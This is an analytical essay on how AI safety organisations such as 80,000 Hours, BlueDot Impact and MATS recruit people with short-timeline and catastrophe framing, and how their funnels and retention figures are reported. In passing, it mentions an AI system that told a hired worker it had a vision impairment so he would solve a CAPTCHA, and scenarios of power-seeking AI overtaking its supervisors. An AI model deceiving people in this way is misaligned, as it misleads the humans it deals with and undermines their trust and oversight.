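# How AI safety recruits with short timelines and high risk estimates, and who applies, finishes and stays

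## What are urgency and catastrophe framing, and who uses them to recruit?

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, estimates that a few thousand people work in the field, compared with the millions who work on conventional social issues. Several organisations exist largely to expand it. They publish articles and videos, teach introductory courses, run research fellowships and refer candidates to employers. This is called field-building, and it aims to increase the number, skill and coordination of people working on AI safety.

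The case that field-builders put to a newcomer usually leans on two beliefs, one about time and one about danger.

A timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or some similar threshold, will arrive. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but organisations define it differently. 80,000 Hours, for example, describes systems that can do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks, such as scientific research or running a business. Timelines that use different thresholds are therefore forecasts of different events. A timeline is more useful as a probability by a date ("40% by 2035") than as a single year, because a year alone doesn't show how sure the forecaster is.

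A risk estimate is a stated probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future) or something of comparable size. People often give one without saying by when, or whether they are assuming that somebody builds AGI, which makes the number hard to interpret. Short timelines and high risk estimates don't imply each other. Someone can expect AGI in three years and think it will go fine, or expect it in 2080 and think it will probably kill everyone.

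### Deadline and disaster

Urgency framing presents a choice as pressing because little time is left to act, while catastrophe framing presents it as important because the possible outcome is extinction or another irreversible disaster. The two usually appear together in AI safety, so the distinction is easy to miss.

For catastrophe on its own, take pandemics. BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory courses, offers one on biosecurity to people "working to build a pandemic-proof world". The stakes could hardly be higher, and the pitch has no date in it. A person could read it, spend four years on a degree, take up the work afterwards, and have done nothing that the argument tells against. (The course does have an application deadline. That is a fact about a form, and it doesn't count as urgency framing here.)

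One reason 80,000 Hours gives for its focus on AI is that people are still forming the laws, norms and institutions around AI, so there is an opportunity to shape them. This argument would work equally well in a campaign about copyright, because it appeals to urgency without mentioning catastrophe, unlike much of the list.

Some organizations combine urgency and catastrophe framing. In its description of itself on a job board, BlueDot Impact calls the gap between the speed of AI and the growth of the safety workforce "the most dangerous mismatch of our time". 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) paired the plausible arrival of AGI by 2030 with "significant risks" and a "window of opportunity".

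Some recruiting copy uses neither urgency nor catastrophe framing. The BlueDot Impact home page opens with the claim that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well, an argument from scarcity which implies that one more person would make a big difference. 80,000 Hours constantly refers to the world's most pressing problems, but it judges how pressing a problem is by importance, tractability and neglectedness, not by a deadline, though a newcomer may well think the word implies one.

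Framing is a choice of what to put first and how to state it, and it can matter a good deal even when the underlying belief doesn't change. In its general strategy document, 80,000 Hours expects highly capable AI "likely by 2040", and "potentially much sooner". It explains in a footnote that it picked conservative dates so that the text would age well. In 2025 it called AGI by 2030 plausible. A forecaster who put the chances at 30% by 2030 and 70% by 2040 (invented numbers) could honestly write either sentence. Someone who reads the 2040 sentence will probably think about a career, and someone who reads the 2030 sentence about the next few years.

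A frame is sincere if the people using it believe it, and accurate if the evidence supports it. A recruiter can believe a poorly supported forecast, or repeat a well-supported one without believing it because it fills places. A frame can also be neither sincere nor accurate. So neither an alarming message's success in bringing in applicants nor the conviction of the people sending it would show whether the message is true.

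There is some evidence that these organisations sincerely believe timelines may be short, because they have planned around that possibility. 80,000 Hours restarted a dormant headhunting service in 2023, partly because it had come to think transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon, which made programmes with quick effects more attractive. MATS, a research fellowship, said in 2023 that it was trying to get many people working on AI safety in parallel. It conceded that if timelines are long, slower and more careful work looks wiser and rapid growth is itself a risk. People who saw short timelines as just a slogan would have little reason to plan this way, though their sincerity doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

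### Three organisations

80,000 Hours is the oldest of the three, and it did not initially focus on AI. Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded it in 2011; the EA Forum wiki gives the month as July, and MacAskill gives it as October. According to 80,000 Hours' *Find a fulfilling career that does good*, the two were about to graduate from Oxford, wanted to make a difference, and found that standard careers advice said little about which paths would do the most good. The name refers to the hours in a working life. The organisation developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and its early advice strongly emphasised "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. From about 2015 it moved towards direct work in research, advocacy and policy, and it has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. It now runs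 a website, a podcast, a video channel, a job board that lists about 5,000 roles a year, a headhunting service and some 1,400 advising calls a year, all free. Its intended audience is English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45 and "unusually high in ability", and it also counts the language models that serve them.

BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Its founders complained that people who wanted to work on AI safety could not find where to start. Jamie Bernardi, a co-founder, recalls in *Johnian*, a publication of St John's College, Cambridge, that it took him four years to reach the front of the field and that he thought others should have a faster way in. Demand grew, and in August 2022 the team behind the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and a sister course on alternative proteins turned the project into an organisation.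 The founding announcement describes talented people who want some support before they switch careers, and mentions no deadline or disaster. The free online courses put about eight people in a group with a facilitator, for five days of intensive study or about five weeks part-time. They are aimed at working professionals such as engineers, researchers and policy staff. BlueDot Impact has since added in-person programmes and grants for people who leave a job to enter the field. Its *About us* page reports over 10,000 people trained and $71 million raised.

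MATS came out of the same Cambridge course. SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, started it as a trial in late 2021 to get more people working on alignment theory, by helping them move from finishing a reading group to doing research as a job. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, and "theory" here meant reasoning from first principles rather than running experiments. The organisers asked the Cambridge course's mentors to suggest promising participants, interviewed them, and then paid them for six weeks, at ten hours a week, to work through a reading list and to distil and extend an existing piece of research. Evan Hubinger, then the only mentor, judged the results and chose who would go on to two months of original work. MATS is now an independent non-profit. Its Winter 2027 fellowship lasts twelve weeks in Berkeley and London,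 pays $6,400 a month plus housing and meals, and covers security and governance as well as alignment. MATS draws undergraduates with research promise, doctoral students, engineers from industry and people from policy, and it wants them to be committed to AI safety in particular rather than to a career in AI generally. It uses both frames mildly in its standard description of itself, where it calls reducing risks from powerful AI "one of the world's most urgent and talent-constrained challenges".

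### The funnel

Field-builders often describe the route into the field as a pipeline or funnel that runs from first contact through application, admission and completion to a job, with fewer people left at each stage. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* divides it into discovering AI safety, starting to care about it, acquiring skills and choosing a job. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) sorts the programs in the middle into levels: BlueDot's courses are level one, technical training is level two, part-time unpaid fellowships are level three, and full-time paid ones such as MATS are level four. Each level adds career capital (the skills, credentials, connections and savings that let a person contribute more later), and the next level selects for it.

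| Stage | 80,000 Hours | BlueDot Impact | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Articles, podcast, videos | Short self-paced course | |
| Introductory course | | Main activity | |
| Skills and research | | Project course | Main activity |
| Job | Advising, job board, headhunting | Introductions to employers, grants | Mentors and contacts at employers |

The three refer people to one another. MATS sends newcomers to BlueDot for background and job-seekers to the 80,000 Hours career guide and job board. SERI's 2022 call for MATS applicants described the ideal candidate as already knowing as much as a graduate of the Cambridge course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* tells prospective students that the organisation runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course", and that staff look out for strong participants and introduce them to employers and fellowships.

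One mid-career grantmaker went through the recruitment funnel more or less backwards. In a comment under *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, they described being vaguely aware of AI safety for years and getting serious only after seeing a well-paid job advertised on LinkedIn. Their application failed. A college friend at the hiring organisation sent them some links, including 80,000 Hours, from which they learned what the field looked like and how urgent the problem was. They later completed a BlueDot course. The advertisement, the friend, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot could each be credited with recruiting this person, so adding together the totals from different organisations could count the same person more than once.

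The post's author worries that the metaphor treats people as dots to push through a machine and that outsiders may find it "cult-y". The author also wonders how to make people move through faster, and suggests using urgency framing by telling them that they can act now without waiting for permission and that field-builders are worried about limited time. The author evidently believes that time is limited.

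A percentage from a recruitment funnel means little unless readers know which stage it starts from. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme, 100 get in, 80 finish and 60 of those are working in AI safety two years later. The programme could report that 75% of finishers stayed, a critic could reply that 6% of applicants did, and both would be correct. The programme usually also defines completion and retention itself. Completion means meeting its standard for finishing, such as attendance or a submitted project, and retention means still working on AI safety at a stated time after the programme ended.

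### Who does the counting

Most of the evidence about who applies, finishes and stays comes from the recruiting organisations themselves. They hold the application forms, attendance records and email addresses, so outsiders who want to count people have to ask them for the data. The organisations also have a stake in the results.

Money is the most obvious of these. The services are free, so donors pay for them, and donors want results. On a fundraising page from about 2024, 80,000 Hours presented its track record alongside its request for money. Its largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had already covered 80% of the round. Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the early growth of MATS, with $195,000 in one early set of grants and $1,240,840 for the fourth cohort. It categorized the fourth-cohort funding as growing the community that works on global catastrophic risk.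 Outside evaluations also tend to come from funders or rely on their judgement. 80,000 Hours was rated highly in a survey Open Philanthropy ran in 2020, but there is no public version of Open Philanthropy's larger 2023 survey. Giving What We Can's *80,000 Hours* cites the judgement of Longview, a grantmaker that has given 80,000 Hours money.

Recruitment creates the same incentive. BlueDot Impact's home page advertises its graduates' success in finding jobs, and MATS includes its alumni's employment record in the email that invites applications. These figures are still evidence, but the organizations chose them to attract applicants.

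80,000 Hours has been unusually open about how incentives shape its reports. It nearly did not publish its review of 2023 to mid-2025, because it was not raising money at the time. It warned readers that the short version was "more positively framed than it otherwise would be", partly because difficulties are harder to write about clearly. The review still includes bad news, reporting that after $4.8 million of paid marketing, the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as the organisation wanted.

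Even a scrupulous programme has trouble establishing what it caused. MATS says it has "accelerated" more than 630 researchers, a word that can cover both people who would not be working in the field without the programme (counterfactual entrants) and people who would have come anyway, but later or less well prepared (accelerated entrants). To tell them apart, a programme has to ask people what they would otherwise have done, which they may not know.

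Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. It can make some figures in a report too low and others too high. Missing replies lower a count of placements, and 80,000 Hours thinks its tally of job-board placements may be up to three times too low because of delays and gaps in reporting. But if the people who failed to find work are the ones who stop answering email, a success rate will look better than it is.

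## What has 80,000 Hours told people about the risk and the time left?

80,000 Hours began ranking AI first in 2016. For most of the time since, it based its case on the size of the danger, and any date it gave was distant or vague. In 2025 it started leading with a date, and in early 2026 it pushed that date back.

### The risk estimates

The organisation makes its case for each problem in a long article that it calls a problem profile. Robert Wiblin wrote an early one on AI in about 2017. He put the risk of a "serious catastrophe" from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. He estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on making AI safe, and that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1%, which would turn a 10% risk into a 9.9% one. The world was then spending only about $9 million a year on the problem, so doubling the effort would be a cheap way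 to take a tenth of a percentage point off the chance of a global disaster.

Wiblin also drew on surveys of computer scientists to estimate perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, or between 2027 and 2037. He brought this up only to answer people who thought it was too early to start. He wrote that you don't need to be certain your house will burn down to buy fire insurance, and that even if human-level AI were 50 years away, the research might depend on insights that can only come one after another. His pitch was mostly about catastrophe and only a little about urgency. 80,000 Hours now treats much the same years as the ones to plan for.

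Another early version of the text put the figure at "something like 10%" and called the event a "severe, even existential catastrophe". *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk*, a contest entry, repeated that number and credited it to "80,000 Hours' team of AI experts". One of the contest's organisers commented that they wouldn't cite the 80,000 Hours article because it was old and a newer one existed.

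The newer profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, came out on 29 August 2022. In it, Benjamin Hilton (2022) guessed that the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years was around 10%. He based the guess on other people's estimates and said he was very uncertain. He noted that some experts thought the risk was as low as 0.5% and others thought it was much higher than 50%, and he was open to either being right. The profile mainly represented his own views. The website director and the chief executive broadly agreed with its conclusions, but he warned that the dozens of people who had commented on drafts wouldn't all agree with everything in it.

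Hilton gave almost no deadline in his summary, beyond expecting substantial progress in AI "in the next few decades". One reader's *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* cited a "nontrivial chance" of transformative AI within 15 years as a reason to start preparing, though the reader mixed in their own thoughts.

80,000 Hours replaced Hilton's article with *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi, first published in July 2025. It covers one danger, that AI systems with goals of their own will seek power and take control of the future away from people. Qureshi (2025) explained in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* that the old article had treated this as the main concern but hadn't focused on it exclusively. Qureshi also described the old case as mostly theoretical, whereas the new one draws on experiments and incidents.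 The new article opens with an AI system that hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA and told him that it had a vision impairment.

The new profile does not include the 10% estimate or any other figure of the organisation's own. Fenwick and Qureshi said they felt very uncertain and listed other people's estimates. Several of these came through Joe Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI informed much of the article. Another came from Katja Grace's survey of thousands of AI researchers, and some came from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

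| Who gave the estimate | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of Carlsmith's report, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 0.00002% to over 77% |
| Carlsmith | The same | 5%, later above 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | The same | Median of 0.3%, then 1% as a group after discussion |
| AI researchers in Grace's survey, 2023 | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction | Median of 5% |
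| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% on average |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | 0.38% |

Fenwick and Qureshi thought the true risk was probably higher than these figures, because evidence since the surveys suggested that very powerful AI was closer, leaving less time to solve the problems. Their risk estimate therefore depends partly on their timeline, so the two are not independent arguments. A reader who doubts the short timeline has a reason to lower the risk estimate too.

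They also wrote that even a 1% chance of something like human extinction would be worth taking very seriously. By that standard, it hardly matters whether Grace's respondents or Carlsmith's more worried reviewers are right, though the tournament's superforecasters still put the risk below 1%. But the 1% threshold alone isn't a reason to choose work on AI, since it applies equally to an engineered pandemic. Fenwick and Qureshi's case for AI in particular also depends on 80,000 Hours' own judgement that, of all the threats it has looked into, AI seems the most likely to end in existential catastrophe.

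These profiles don't show a trend in the organisation's estimate, because they cover different risks. Wiblin was guessing at the risk of serious catastrophes, Hilton at the risk of existential ones from AI of any kind, and Fenwick and Qureshi wrote about takeover by power-seeking systems. The tone of the conclusion did change. Hilton wrote that AI catastrophe "may be" the world's most pressing problem. By February 2026, Qureshi (2026) wrote in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that the challenges of advanced AI "are" the most pressing problems, in a summary that gave no percentage.

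### "By 2030" becomes "within the next decade"

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours made near dates central to its message, announcing that its proactive effort would go into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. In the original announcement, it described AGI by 2030 as plausible but "far from guaranteed", and much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It planned to leave its old articles online and keep listing other kinds of job, subject to a higher bar. But it would write almost nothing new unless the topic mattered for making AI go well, and would do little or no research into careers in other fields. It called the decision a bet that might not work out.

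80,000 Hours has since changed the announcement on its website. Through January 2026, the page referred to AGI by 2030, according to a footnote. By August 2026, 80,000 Hours was calling it plausible that companies would develop AGI "within the next decade". It still considers AGI by 2030 plausible, but now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, and gives each period a probability of less than half.

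Quite different forecasts fit that description. To use invented numbers, it fits someone who gives 20% to AGI arriving before 2030, 25% to 2030–35 and 55% to later or never, and also someone who gives 40%, 45% and 15%. The first person puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 45% and the second at 85%. Even so, the footnote is much more informative than either headline phrase, and 80,000 Hours could have changed the wording without telling anyone.

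The new phrase is also harder to check. If a forecast of "by 2030" is wrong, everybody will be able to see that once 2030 has passed. But "within the next decade" means 2036 to someone who reads it in 2026 and 2038 to someone who reads it in 2028, so there is no point at which it can be judged wrong unless the forecaster attaches a date.

On 3 July 2026, five months after 80,000 Hours removed "by 2030" from its announcement, its short introduction to the subject still opened with the chance of a technological explosion before 2030 and had a section headed "Why AGI could be here by 2030". The organisation still thinks that date plausible, so the two pages don't contradict each other. But a newcomer who read only the introduction would have learned the 2025 forecast and wouldn't have known that the organisation now thought the following five years more likely.

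### The primer as a recruiting text

That introduction is 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, which co-founder Benjamin Todd wrote as a preview of a longer careers guide. Its evidence on what AI can do runs to the end of 2024.

Todd's summary opens with the claim that the chance of an AGI-driven technological explosion before 2030 is "high enough to act on". He then cites the danger and the small number of people working on it, and concludes that helping is likely the highest-impact thing a person can do, if they might be able to. He says there are hundreds of jobs, many of them non-technical, and gives different instructions to people with and without experience. The summary ends with the organisation's free advice and job board. An invitation to join more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers follows, before the evidence.

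The body of the primer makes the same points in roughly the same order, but Todd adds other appeals. He says the reader could be one of fewer than 10,000 people working full time on one of the most important transitions in history. He also says that AI is one of the hottest topics in the world, and that many of the jobs pay well or lead to well-paid alternatives. He never gives a percentage for AGI by 2030 or for catastrophe, so readers have no figure for what counts as "high enough".

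Todd's case for a near date starts from two trends. Each year, developers use about four times as much computing power for training, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these give a twelvefold increase a year, or roughly 20,000-fold over the four years he expects the trends to last. From this he sees a good chance that by 2028 AI agents will surpass people at coding and reasoning and complete projects of several weeks on their own. But this growth takes an ever larger share of GDP and ever more researchers, and he expects it to run into bottlenecks around 2028 to 2032. He concludes that, "to a first approximation", either AGI arrives in the next five years or progress slows significantly.

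This argument is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than a hurried reader might draw. If Todd is right about the inputs, AGI is more likely in any one of the next few years than in a typical year after the bottlenecks. The argument doesn't show how likely AGI is before the slowdown, so someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 70% could both accept every step. Only one half of the "either/or" puts pressure on the reader, because in the other half there is more time than people feared.

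The 2026 footnote fits this step a little awkwardly. Five years from early 2025 ends in 2030, and 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI is more likely in the five years after that, when Todd expected progress to start slowing. The two views can be compatible, because he expected the bottlenecks to take effect over several years, and a longer period can hold more total probability without any single year in it being likelier. For instance, a 20% chance over the four years before 2030 averages 5 percentage points a year, while 24% over the next five averages 4.8. Still, the dilemma was sharper when the likeliest years all came before the expected slowdown. Phrases like "the next five years" and "the next decade" also refer to later dates for people who read them later.

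Todd does include serious warnings. He writes that it's extremely hard to know whether one's work makes things better or worse, and that people who feel confident about it probably aren't thinking carefully enough. He says AGI may not come soon, and everyone should have a backup plan or take steps that would still leave them in a reasonable position if it doesn't. He warns that people who become prominent in the field will be closely scrutinized, that many others will be convinced that what they are doing is deeply wrong, and that "daily confrontation with existential stakes can be overwhelming."

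The summary at the top includes the deadline and the job board but none of these warnings. The warning about doing harm doesn't appear until around the middle, and the rest come after the advice on finding a job.

The warning about harm also fits the pitch less well than Todd acknowledges. If people can't easily tell whether their work helps, then calling it the highest-impact option depends on an average over good and bad results that nobody can tell apart in advance. Todd does say "in expectation", which covers this, and he adds that not everyone should do the work. But a newcomer would find it hard to understand all that from "in expectation".

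He is more measured about how fast people should move. Asked in effect whether they should drop everything, he mostly tells them to think about their impact over a longer period, and he thinks a year spent becoming more productive is probably worthwhile. 80,000 Hours is blunter in *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, which was using the later date by the second half of 2026. It tells most readers that they "should seriously consider dropping what they're doing" to help advanced AI go well.

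That page also gives a reason for urgency that doesn't depend much on when AGI arrives. AI now helps to build AI, and if this turns into a feedback loop, 80,000 Hours writes, AGI could come with only a few months' warning. Anyone who accepts this can't safely wait for a sign that AGI is close, even if they think it is probably 15 years off. But the argument depends heavily on the feedback loop happening, and readers can easily miss that condition.

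80,000 Hours gives arguments against its own position on the same page. It says that AI companies may be missing insights that take many years to find, and that development may hit bottlenecks. It also says that markets and governments aren't behaving as though a radical transformation were near, and that this alone is a reason to ask why. On the danger, it grants that AI systems may turn out to be easy to steer, that slow progress would give researchers time to catch problems, and that many past fears about technology came to nothing. The questions and answers near the bottom include reasons for not joining, such as being far better suited to other work or finding the arguments unconvincing. The sentence about dropping what you're doing comes directly after those reasons.

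### A video and a book

80,000 Hours launched a dedicated video programme in 2025 to reach a wider audience. The programme's aims were to cause career changes, raise the status of relevant ideas and motivate people to act. The organisation's review of 2023 to mid-2025 described a plan for "personality-driven" videos about AI risks. Aric Floyd presents them on the YouTube channel AI in Context, which launched on 9 July 2025.

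The channel's first long video, at 34 minutes, was about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass the people supervising them. The scenario has a deadline in its title and a catastrophe as its subject, so the video presented both short timelines and high risk to people who may never have heard of AI safety. It gained nearly two million views in its first week and had reached 5.1 million by the time of the review. By then the channel had more than 150,000 subscribers, over three times as many as the organisation's main channel. People spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' material in part of 2025 as in all of 2024, largely because of video.

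View counts don't show how many people watched, or how many changed careers. When 80,000 Hours published those numbers, it hadn't yet decided how to measure the programme, and it still considered which tone and topics would have the most impact an open question. It had some reason for caution, because it had suspected that people who watch its podcast on YouTube are less engaged than those who listen elsewhere.

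According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, the video team's next big release, in October 2025, was "If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one", about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The video passed three million views. The team then started on a video about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it doubled its core staff.

The organisation's own book sounds much gentler. 80,000 Hours arranged for Penguin Random House to publish a new edition of its general career guide, scheduled for late May 2026. Two new chapters cover AI, one on its effects on the job market and one on why it is the most pressing issue facing society. 80,000 Hours said the rest still focuses on finding a fulfilling career that does a lot of good. Someone who picks the book up in a bookshop is presumably looking for career advice and comes across the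 argument about AI along the way, whereas someone who clicks on the video hears about the deadline first.

### The objections of 2025

The book also came up in the argument over the strategy. A commenter called Rocky wrote under the original announcement that they found the new direction valuable, even exciting, but were deeply sad to lose the old 80,000 Hours. Over thirteen years it had built a careers service that covered many causes, and had earned trust and a high place in search results that no newcomer could quickly match. Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to keep at least a lean version of that service and to launch the AI work under another name.

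In a 2024 survey of people in effective altruism, which 80,000 Hours cites, 59% said the organisation was important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. This suggests that many of them encountered 80,000 Hours early on. But the survey covered people who stayed, so it can't show how many others looked at the site and left.

Rocky also argued that short timelines don't make other problems go away. If transformative AI is five years away, the world needs its specialists in nuclear risk and biosecurity to do their best work now, whether or not they accept that timeline. A service that could help these specialists starting from their own views would be useful even to someone who cared only about AI.

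A member of staff replied in the same thread that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still build one, but had to decide what to do with the staff, site and connections it already had. The existing website didn't reflect the urgency the team thought was warranted, and they wanted to be honest about that. The old articles would stay up, the general career guide would remain central, and work on nuclear and biological risks would still count where it was relevant to AI. The staff member also conceded that the organisation might reach its traditional audience less well, and that this could reduce its impact on AI.

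The honesty argument is the strongest part of this. 80,000 Hours had said for nine years that AI came first, and if its staff also believed that AGI might be five years away, a website that presented the choice of problem as more or less open would have been misleading. Staff and critics also meant different things by neutrality. The organisation calls itself "cause-impartial", meaning that it will back whichever problem it thinks matters most, even if that leads it to recommend only one. Rocky wanted an adviser who would help people whatever they had concluded. Later in the thread, Rocky said they would never have called 80,000 Hours "cause agnostic".

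The reply adequately explained why the main site had to change. It only partly answered the concern about other causes, since an old article about nuclear weapons is useful only until it goes out of date. It was much weaker on who would do the job instead. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours named Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers as alternatives and invited others to start new ones. That doesn't answer Rocky's complaint that smaller and newer projects couldn't fill the gap in the short term.

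The announcement was also vague about what would make the organisation change course. The organisation set a "reasonably high threshold" for doing so and promised to look for signs that the plan was going wrong, such as new information about the trajectory of AI. But it didn't name a specific sign, or anything that would count against the plan if it hadn't happened by a certain date. The staff member who replied to Rocky said only that the team would watch its results, look for unexpected downsides and compare events with its expectations.

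Since then, 80,000 Hours has revised one of those expectations and now considers AGI more likely to arrive after 2030 than before. That change may well be too small to justify abandoning the strategy, since AGI in 2033 would still be soon. But 80,000 Hours hasn't stated what would make it abandon the strategy, so outsiders can't tell whether this change came close. In August 2026, a year and a half after the announcement, the page with the revised date still said that 80,000 Hours was "planning to identify" the signs.

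## What do courses, fellowships and student groups tell people?

80,000 Hours mostly reaches people through articles and videos, which they can leave after a minute. An introductory course takes about 25 hours, which is long enough to teach the evidence behind a forecast and to assign work by someone who thinks the forecast is wrong. Programmes have used that time quite differently, and some of their reading lists are more cautious than their advertisements.

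### BlueDot's courses

Richard Ngo, who has worked as a researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, designed the curriculum of the Cambridge course that grew into BlueDot Impact. He announced the January to March 2022 round in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*. He didn't appeal to urgency. He expected the course to be most useful to people with a background in mathematics, computer science or machine learning. Participants finished with a project, which he recommended partly because the field was so new that there was lots of room to explore.

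The last core reading in the first required week covered timelines. It was a 30-minute summary of "biological anchors", a method that estimates how much computing power it would take to train neural networks as large as human brains to do highly impactful tasks, and when that will be feasible. Ngo gave the method's estimate as probably within four decades, or by the early 2060s, and called it highly uncertain. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, a version from later in 2022, Ngo told groups not to dwell on this reading, because most of the course didn't depend on strong claims about when AGI would arrive. He did want them to consider what evidence would change their minds in either direction.

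The third week covered catastrophe, after a week on how AI systems might acquire goals that nobody intended. The core readings disagreed about how things would go wrong. One described a sudden "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself, and another described two routes to disaster that come before any explosion. But nobody in the core readings for the first three weeks argued that the whole worry was misplaced. Ngo made surveys of expert opinion and the economist Robin Hanson's doubts about an intelligence explosion optional reading. The discussion prompts left more room for dissent. One asked how the claim that people will eventually build transformative AGI might turn out to be false, and how likely that was.

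Ngo had made a reading on whether AGI would have goals at all optional. A former participant, who had never considered before the course that AGI might not pursue goals, pointed out that the required readings for that week now took large-scale goals for granted. Ngo agreed that the question was important and swapped part of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI into the required readings. By the later version, Carlsmith's report was optional again and a paper by Ngo was required. Beginners can't easily tell which assumptions are in dispute, so it matters a good deal which readings a course makes optional.

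At the start of 2024, BlueDot Impact estimated that over 100 local groups were using its curricula. It described its courses as a space for students to "evaluate arguments for why a given topic matters". In *Unit 1* of its 2023 alignment course, the core reading on forecasts was "Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". The reading on the intelligence explosion had moved from the third week to the first, and a survey of when researchers expect AI to exceed human performance was still optional.

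BlueDot Impact now advertises its flagship course, *AGI Strategy*, in a different tone. It addresses people who are "Optimistic and concerned" and who already doubt that the companies building AGI have a serious plan. BlueDot says the course will examine how quickly the transition could happen and what would lead to "extraordinary flourishing rather than catastrophic harm". It wants people who are ready to act and tells them that it doesn't care about their CVs.

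On the page, BlueDot quotes four leaders rather than giving its own timeline or risk estimate. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, speaks of a "narrowing window of opportunity". Google's Sundar Pichai mentions humanity losing control, and David Sacks, whom the page lists as the White House's AI and crypto czar, calls AGI a potential successor species. The quotations are persuasive, particularly the one from Sacks, who also says he is all in favour of accelerating technological progress. But readers can't tell from "could" how likely Amodei's date is, and as the head of an AI company he has commercial reasons to expect a lot from AI. BlueDot doesn't quote anyone who thinks AGI is far off.

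The course begins more gently than the page might suggest. In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, participants consider what future they want. The second unit covers the trends behind AI progress and whether it will accelerate. The third is the first about harm, and participants choose among concentration of power, gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence as AI takes over their roles), catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. None of the headings mention misalignment, which had a whole week in Ngo's course, and no session is devoted to the case that AGI is distant or the danger overstated.

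The last unit is about what to do next. Choosing a focus, studying it and making a plan take 2 hours 45 minutes, almost as long as the whole unit on AI progress. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* provides a template for a personal action plan. One participant, who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, wrote in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course* that the course treats incentives, coordination failures and institutional capacity as the real drivers. That description sounds more like a public policy course than a warning about short timelines.

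The pace of the courses has changed more than the amount of work. Ngo's course took about 25 hours of reading and discussion over seven weeks, plus several more weeks for a project. BlueDot's course also takes 25 hours, but people who "want to move fast" can finish it in five days.

BlueDot Impact had already tried the five-day format in 2025 with a course for beginners, which it advertised on the ground that "AI is evolving fast" and so is the need for capable people to shape it. In another listing, for *Intro to Transformative AI*, it wrote that the "risks and opportunities" of AI were evolving at unprecedented speed. Both pitches are mildly urgent and barely suggest catastrophe. The argument is also incomplete, because fast change doesn't by itself create a deadline. Smartphones changed quickly for a decade, and someone who started designing apps in the fifth year wasn't too late. To establish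 a deadline, BlueDot would have to add that some chance to influence AI is going to disappear.

Some of BlueDot's recruiting uses neither an urgent nor a catastrophic frame. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* describes its intended students as professionals in fields such as law, diplomacy and journalism who want to bring "informed judgment" to their work, and as people exploring a next step. They should come ready to defend and revise their views.

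### What MATS asks and teaches

MATS expects applicants to know about AI risk before they apply. In its guidance, it says they should be familiar with "AI risk models" (accounts of how AI could cause harm) and with the goal of reducing catastrophic risks. All applicants answer general questions about their motivation and their interest in AI safety, and mentors look for "mission alignment" along with research ability. The guidance includes no date for AGI, no probability of disaster and no reason to hurry.

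A sceptic could learn the risk models without believing them, but would find it harder to show mission alignment without being persuaded or pretending to be.

MATS has taught timelines to its scholars as a question open to debate. In the winter of 2023–24, it invited them to weekly discussions of strategy. Reviewers had found that the previous summer's scholars were much better at planning their research than at explaining how it would help. Ronny Fernandez, the main author of the reading list, asked scholars which assumptions in the forecasting models they rejected, and what they would need to observe to believe that AGI was no more than ten years, five years or six months away.

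In another week, scholars discussed how the time left should affect the choice of research projects, and read a piece on how people might align transformative AI if it came very soon. In the discussion of regulation, Fernandez asked scholars when it would be best for AGI to arrive, and whether that was earlier or later than they expected. Fernandez tried to be "somewhat" impartial, and included a lot of material despite disagreeing with it.

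Daniel Filan revised the MATS curriculum for summer 2024, which spent a week on how and when transformative AI would be made. The core readings included a dialogue on whether scaling up language models would be enough. The optional readings compared three forecasters' timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo expected transformative AI within ten years, Ajeya Cotra's median estimate was 13 years, and Ege Erdil thought it would take 40.

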